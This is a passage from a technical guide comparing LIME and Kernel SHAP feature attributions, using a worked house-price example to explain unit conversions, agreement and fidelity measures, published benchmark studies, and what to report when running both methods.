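To put LIME on Kernel SHAP's scale, the user can turn the bins off and multiply each slope by the row's distance from the average:

```python
flat = LimeTabularExplainer(
    train, mode="regression", feature_names=names,
    discretize_continuous=False, random_state=0)
exp = flat.explain_instance(row, house_price, num_features=3)

slopes = dict(exp.as_map()[1])
distance = (row - flat.scaler.mean_) / flat.scaler.scale_
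[slopes[j] * distance[j] for j in range(3)]   # about 21.5, 41.5, 30.0
```

The results are almost the same as Kernel SHAP's 22, 42 and 30, and the ranking is identical. The bins therefore cause nearly all of the disagreement for this house.

The remaining half a point comes from the term that multiplies area by location. Kernel SHAP assigns 4.4 to each unit of area, the effect of one unit at a location score of 70, which is halfway between the average of 50 and this house's 90. LIME's weighted samples center on a score of about 65, where the effect is 4.3. The difference would be larger in a model with more features, because LIME's default kernel gets wider. With ten features, the weighted samples would center only about 15% of the way from the average house to the explained one, compared with 37% here. Kernel SHAP would still use the halfway point for a product of two features.

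Sampling around the explained row instead gives 24, 44 and 30. Area and location each get the full joint amount of 4, which Kernel SHAP splits between them, and the intercept is 4 lower to compensate.

A user who has only LIME's default output can still convert part of it into contributions relative to the average house. Each of the house's bins contains a quarter of the training rows, so its indicator averages ¼, and its contribution in the surrogate is the coefficient multiplied by ¾. The contributions are about 50.7 for area, 38.2 for location and 37.5 for age, which add to a base of about 200 to give the surrogate's prediction of 326.4. For a category or an uneven bin, the factor is 1 minus the share of training rows that meet the condition. For example, if `heating=gas` has a coefficient of +20 and 60% of the training houses have gas, its contribution is +8.

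This conversion corrects the reference but not the house's position within its bin, so area still comes first. The bins have the same effect on Kernel SHAP. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) shows that, for Kernel SHAP, putting a feature into bins before the model receives it is exactly the same as explaining the original model with binned values in both the explained row and the background. If every value in the house data becomes its bin's average, the example house has an area of 62.5, a location score of 87.5 and an age of 12.5, and Kernel SHAP ranks its features in LIME's order:

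| Calculation | Area | Location | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | +22 | +42 | +30 |
| LIME without bins, slope × distance | +21.5 | +41.5 | +30.0 |
| Default LIME × ¾ | +50.7 | +38.2 | +37.5 |
| Kernel SHAP on binned values | +54.7 | +42.2 | +37.5 |

### When the conversion fails

The conversion works here because the house-price formula is smooth and nearly linear, but it does not make LIME's slopes correct for a model with jumps. For example, the tree from the LIME section adds 100 to the price if the area is above 60, so it adds nothing for a house with an area of 55. It adds 100 to the price of 40% of all houses, or 40 on average, so Kernel SHAP gives area a value of −40 for this house when the background covers all houses.

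Default LIME gives area a contribution of about +31. Without bins, LIME fits an upward slope through the jump and multiplies it by the house's distance of +5 to get about +8. Both results have the wrong sign if read as comparisons with the average house. The surrogate's R-squared is a partial warning, because it would be only about 0.6 if the tree used no other feature, compared with 0.99 for the house-price formula.

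### Measuring agreement

Several studies measure how well two explanations agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lists six measures, four of which use only the k features with the largest attributions, ignoring signs:

top-k overlap = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

sign agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists with the same sign) / k

Two stricter versions, rank agreement and signed rank agreement, count a feature only if it also has the same position in both lists. The other two measures use all the features. Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference d between each feature's two ranks, with M features:

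rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (M × (M² − 1))

The rank correlation between the two explanations is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

Here are some of these measures for the example house, with each version of LIME compared with Kernel SHAP:

| LIME output | Top-1 overlap | Top-2 overlap | Sign agreement, k = 3 | Rank correlation | Pairwise agreement |
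|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| default | 0 | ½ | 1 | −0.5 | ⅓ |
| slopes without bins | 0 | ½ | ⅔ | −0.5 | ⅓ |
| slope × distance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table omits top-3 overlap because it would be 1 in every row. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) points out that top-k overlap is 1 by definition when k equals the number of features. More generally, two random rankings of M features have an average top-k overlap of k/M. If two methods share on average half of their top five features in a model with ten, that is no better than chance.

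Rank correlation is unreliable with few features. With three features and no ties, it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Default LIME's coefficients for location and age are so close that 42% of runs with 5,000 samples rank age above location. If area stays in first place, swapping the other two moves the correlation with Kernel SHAP from −0.5 to −1, even though the explanation is nearly the same.

Many unimportant features can also distort the correlation. Suppose two features out of ten dominate a prediction and both methods rank them first and second, while the other eight have tiny attributions that each method ranks in random order. The correlation would average only 0.49, while top-2 overlap would be 1.

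All six measures use only signs and positions, so they can be used to compare outputs in different units, but the comparison is not always meaningful. For example, the middle row of the table compares slopes with contributions. The slope for age is negative because a higher age lowers the price, but the contribution is positive because this house's low age raises it.

Measuring the distance between the two lists of attributions directly requires a common scale. Dividing each attribution by its list's total does not provide one, because the resulting percentages still refer to different comparisons. Area's share, for example, is 40% for default LIME and 23% for Kernel SHAP.

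### Testing each explanation against the model

Agreement between the methods does not show that either is right. Other tests compare each explanation with the model, but many favor one method because of how they are designed.

Kernel SHAP's attributions and base value add up to the model's prediction of 294, while LIME's surrogate gives 326.4. Sarpong and Commey note that a method built to match the prediction passes this test trivially. This match therefore doesn't show whether Kernel SHAP has divided the total correctly among the features.

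A fidelity test measures how closely the surrogate reproduces the model's predictions on perturbed samples. LIME chooses its coefficients to match those predictions, so the test favors LIME, especially on the samples LIME used for the fit.

For the linear price formula 50 + 4A + Q − G, an analyst can work out the right answer and measure each method's error against it. If the right answer is each coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, the values for the example house are 20, 40 and 30. Kernel SHAP gives these exactly, as does LIME without bins after the conversion. Default LIME gives 66.7, 50 and 50, an average error of 25.6. If the right answer is instead the coefficients themselves (4, 1 and −1), LIME without bins recovers them once the user divides each slope by the column's standard deviation. Kernel SHAP would then appear to rank area too low and give age the wrong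 sign.

**Replacing the top features.** A good explanation should put first the features whose replacement changes the prediction most. This test uses only the ranking, so it is fair across units, but the result depends on the replacement:

| Change to one feature of the house | Area | Location | Age | Matching ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| replace with the average, 50 | 24 | 44 | 30 | Kernel SHAP |
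| average over the other three bins | 44.0 | 57.8 | 42.5 | neither |
| raise by 10 units | 48 | 11 | 10 | default LIME |

The numbers are the absolute changes in the predicted price. Replacing a feature with its average is close to what Kernel SHAP does when it leaves a feature out of a coalition, so this replacement favors Kernel SHAP. Small changes to a feature favor methods that estimate slopes. A study should state its replacement value and preferably try more than one.

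**Infidelity.** Sarpong and Commey describe a measure by Yeh and colleagues that changes the features by random amounts and computes

infidelity = average of (sum of change × attribution − actual drop in the prediction)²

The infidelity formula multiplies an attribution by a change in the feature, so it needs an attribution per unit. Lowering the example house's area by 5 lowers the price by 24. LIME's slope of 4.3 per unit predicts a drop of 21.5, but multiplying Kernel SHAP's attribution of 22 by 5 gives 110. If the test instead treats the change as switching area off, Kernel SHAP's 22 is close to the true drop of 24. An infidelity score is therefore hard to interpret unless the study states how it matched the units.

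Replacement can also produce rows unlike any real house, where the model's prediction may be poor. An alternative is to remove the top features from the data and train a new model. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, but it requires a full training run for each comparison. It also measures something somewhat different, because the new model can rely on correlated features that the old one did not use.

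### What the studies found

The paper that introduced Kernel SHAP contains the first published comparison of the two methods. Lundberg and Lee explained two decision trees and found that the open-source version of LIME gave values that could differ significantly from the Shapley values. Because the experiment measured accuracy against Shapley values, it shows that the two methods estimate different quantities, but not that LIME estimates its own quantity poorly.

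In the puzzle study from "A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions", people's answers matched Shapley values better than LIME. The study rested on the assumption that a good explanation agrees with the one given by people who understand the model. That is hard to check for a real regression model. The paper's experiments date from 2017 and are mainly of historical interest.

Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, tested the two approaches on regression data. The model was a boosted tree ensemble that predicted house prices in the Seattle area with an R-squared of 0.89. Honegger explained 5,355 houses and checked three conditions:

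- **Identity.** Explaining the same house twice should give the same result. SHAP met this condition every time and LIME never did.
- **Separability.** Different houses should get different explanations. Among 28.7 million pairs of houses, LIME broke this condition 134 times and SHAP 28 times.
- **Stability.** Similar houses should get similar explanations. The rank correlation between distances among houses and distances among their explanations averaged 0.49 for LIME and 0.70 for SHAP.

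Honegger concluded that SHAP's explanations are more consistent than LIME's and therefore easier to interpret. The results support this less strongly for Kernel SHAP, because the house-price test used Tree SHAP, an algorithm for tree ensembles that involves no random sampling. The identity condition mostly tests whether the random seed is fixed, since LIME would have met it with a fixed seed, as Honegger notes. LIME's randomness may also help it meet the separability condition, because without randomness two houses that fall in the same bin for every feature would get the same explanation.

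The stability condition does not test accuracy either, since an explainer that ignored the model and returned each house's own feature values would score close to 1. The result is consistent with LIME's binning, though, because two similar houses on either side of a bin border can get very different coefficients.

Honegger ran Kernel SHAP only on a neural network that classified machine failures from 19 features. A single Kernel SHAP explanation took more than five minutes, compared with several seconds for LIME, and explaining about 5,000 rows took over two weeks on three virtual machines.

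*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) compared the methods on two classification datasets, one about income and one about credit. The researchers trained a logistic regression and two boosted tree ensembles, XGBoost and CatBoost, on each dataset. Fidelity scores ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 for LIME and from 0.61 to 0.91 for SHAP.

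The SHAP and LIME scores came from different procedures, so LIME's higher scores aren't clear evidence that it is better. Bodria and colleagues reasoned that SHAP has no local surrogate, so they trained an additional classifier on the sum of each row's SHAP values and scored that classifier. Because of local accuracy, a simple cutoff on this sum should reproduce the model's classes almost perfectly, so a score of 0.61 probably reflects the additional classifier more than the SHAP values.

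They also measured faithfulness, the correlation between a feature's importance and the effect of removing it, on 50 test rows per dataset. SHAP scored higher for all four tree ensembles, for example 0.44 against 0.08 for CatBoost on the income data. LIME scored slightly higher for the logistic regression on the credit data, at 0.23 against 0.19. The standard deviations were mostly around 0.3, so the smaller differences mean little.

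The stability results were mixed. For the CatBoost models, the only ones explained with Kernel SHAP, SHAP was more stable on the income data and LIME was more stable on the credit data. The stability measure divides the change in the explanation by the change in the row, so it also depends on the scale of the attributions.

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, ran a much larger test in May 2026, with 32 classification datasets and three types of model. They grouped the results by the models' accuracy, measured by the F1-score. For rows that every model classified correctly, the results were:

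| Measure | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.57 |
| Average sensitivity to small changes in the row (lower is better) | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.99 to 1.40 |

Kernel SHAP was more faithful than LIME in every accuracy group, while LIME was much steadier. Their selectivity, which measures how the prediction changes as features are removed in order of importance, was nearly the same. But for rows that every model got wrong, LIME was more faithful in the most accurate group, scoring 0.50 against 0.21 for Kernel SHAP.

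These results don't describe the lime and shap packages at their default settings, because Pereira and colleagues used Captum, a library for PyTorch models, with only 200 samples per explanation for both methods. Their datasets had 93 features on average, for which shap would evaluate more than 2,200 coalitions by default. With only 200 coalitions, much of Kernel SHAP's sensitivity may be sampling noise.

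Pereira and colleagues' version of LIME added normally distributed noise to the row and used a kernel width of 0.1, whereas the lime package's default for 25 features is 3.75. With a width of 0.1, a sample that differs from the row by one standard deviation in a single feature gets almost no weight. This narrow kernel may explain LIME's low faithfulness, and Pereira and colleagues suggest that LIME's sensitivity to the width explains its unstable scores.

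The study's faithfulness test favors Feature Ablation, which replaces one feature at a time and records the change in the prediction. Feature Ablation often scored above 0.98, and Pereira and colleagues point out that the faithfulness measure changes features in much the same way.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, from November 2026, isolated the effect of binning one continuous feature by keeping the classifier fixed. Relative to their size, Kernel SHAP's attributions changed more than LIME's in every condition, but LIME's varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between repeated runs. Between 45% and 94% of the rows had large changes in their SHAP attributions although the predicted class stayed the same.

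The feature rankings barely changed, with a median rank correlation above 0.979 and identical top-three lists. Reporting only rankings for a regression model could therefore hide large errors in the dollar amounts.

### How common disagreement is

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* applied the six agreement measures to pairs of explanation methods, on datasets including COMPAS, which records whether defendants reoffended. Sarpong and Commey report that the study covered six methods and four tasks, and that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The order of unimportant features may explain part of this low correlation, as in the ten-feature example above, but disagreement is clearly common.

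How much a disagreement between Kernel SHAP and LIME reveals about the model is less clear. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative only to the extent that the methods use the same reference, perturbations and way of removing features. Otherwise it reflects the settings. The example house supports their argument, since changing one LIME setting removed almost all of the disagreement. They also cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have all of a short list of desirable properties, so some disagreement is unavoidable.

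Agreement between Kernel SHAP and LIME does not prove that either explanation is accurate. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree, which makes the outputs less confusing but does not make the explanations more accurate.

LIME and Kernel SHAP also share a weakness because both query the model on artificial rows. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues in which a model discriminates on real data but behaves harmlessly on artificial rows, so both methods produce explanations that hide the discrimination. Such deception is unlikely in an ordinary house-price project, but a model that extrapolates badly could mislead both methods in a similar way.

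Of the benchmarks above, only Honegger's house-price test used a regression model. The formulas for the agreement measures apply to regression unchanged, but the published scores may not carry over, because a classifier's probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and are often nearly flat far from the boundary between classes, whereas a price can keep rising.

### The case for each method

The strongest practical argument for LIME is that it usually needs far fewer model predictions. In Bodria and colleagues' rough timings for CatBoost on the income data, LIME took about 0.2 seconds and SHAP took about 3 seconds.

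Which method needs fewer predictions depends on the size of Kernel SHAP's background dataset. With ten features and a single reference house, Kernel SHAP needs about 1,000 predictions, fewer than LIME's default of 5,000.

LIME's ranges are also easy to read. An owner can understand "age of 25 or less" without knowing what a base value is. Ranges also suit decisions that depend on thresholds. But the label alone does not show that the coefficient compares this range with all the others.

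LIME also reports an R-squared, whereas shap reports no measure of fit. The R-squared of 0.14 means that LIME's surrogate misses most of the variation in the predictions. Kernel SHAP's attributions can hide a large interaction without any similar sign of a problem in the output.

The user can calculate a similar score for Kernel SHAP from the coalition values. For the example house, the additive fit has an R-squared of 0.99 across the six middle coalitions. That score is not comparable with LIME's 0.14, because each coalition value is an average over the background data, while LIME fits individual predictions.

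Kernel SHAP's advantage is that there is one correct set of Shapley values for a given model, row and background, and a user can calculate it exactly when there are few features. LIME's coefficients also approach fixed values as the number of samples increases, but those values depend on the bins and, for many models, on the kernel width, and there is no natural choice for either setting. However, Kernel SHAP's background is also a choice, and the way Shapley values split an interaction between features is a convention. Shapley values are also of limited use to a reader who wants something else, such as the effect of adding ten units of area.

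Kernel SHAP's exact sum is useful when the explanation has to account for an amount of money. If an owner asks why the price is $94,000 above average, Kernel SHAP can give three amounts that add up to $94,000, which LIME cannot do.

Kernel SHAP is usually the better choice for explaining why a prediction differs from an average or from the prediction for a particular house, if there is enough time to compute it. LIME without bins is suited to explaining how small changes to the row affect the prediction, especially when it samples around the row. Default LIME is suited to readers who want to compare ranges of feature values and can accept a rough fit.

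### What to report when both are run

A report that includes both outputs should print enough for the reader to see that they measure different things. For the example house, this could be a short table:

| Item | Default LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Output explained | predicted price, in thousands of dollars | the same |
| Features | quartile ranges | numerical values |
| Comparison | the other three ranges | two background houses, average price 200 |
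| Settings | kernel width 1.3, 5,000 samples | all coalitions |
| Area, location, age | +67.7, +51.0, +50.0 | +22, +42, +30 |
| Spread over seeds | ±2.5, ±3.9, ±3.6 | none |
| Total, against a prediction of 294 | 326.4 | 294 |
| R-squared of the surrogate | 0.14 | not reported by shap |
| On a common scale | +21.5, +41.5, +30.0 (without bins) | +22, +42, +30 |

If the model has more than 11 features, the report should also give `nsamples`, the `l1_reg` setting and the spread across seeds for the Kernel SHAP column. If it includes an agreement score, it should give the measure and the value of k, and state whether the comparison used raw or converted numbers. It should also list known problems, such as strongly correlated features.

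If the converted numbers still disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest an order for investigating:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and the same features.
2. Compare the references and the ways in which the methods remove features.
3. Measure each method's sampling error against a run with many more samples.
4. Report a real disagreement only if none of these explains the difference.

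For the example house, the investigation would end at the first step, because default LIME explains ranges of feature values and Kernel SHAP explains the exact values. For the tree with a jump at an area of 60, the two methods would still disagree after the conversion, however many samples were added. The next step would be to predict the price at areas of 50, 55, 59 and 61 with everything else unchanged, which would reveal the jump.

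Averaging the two outputs does not give a meaningful result. The average of 67.7 and 22 is 44.85, which is neither a difference between ranges nor a difference from the average house. A report for a homeowner should use the explanation that answers the owner's question and put the other in the technical appendix.
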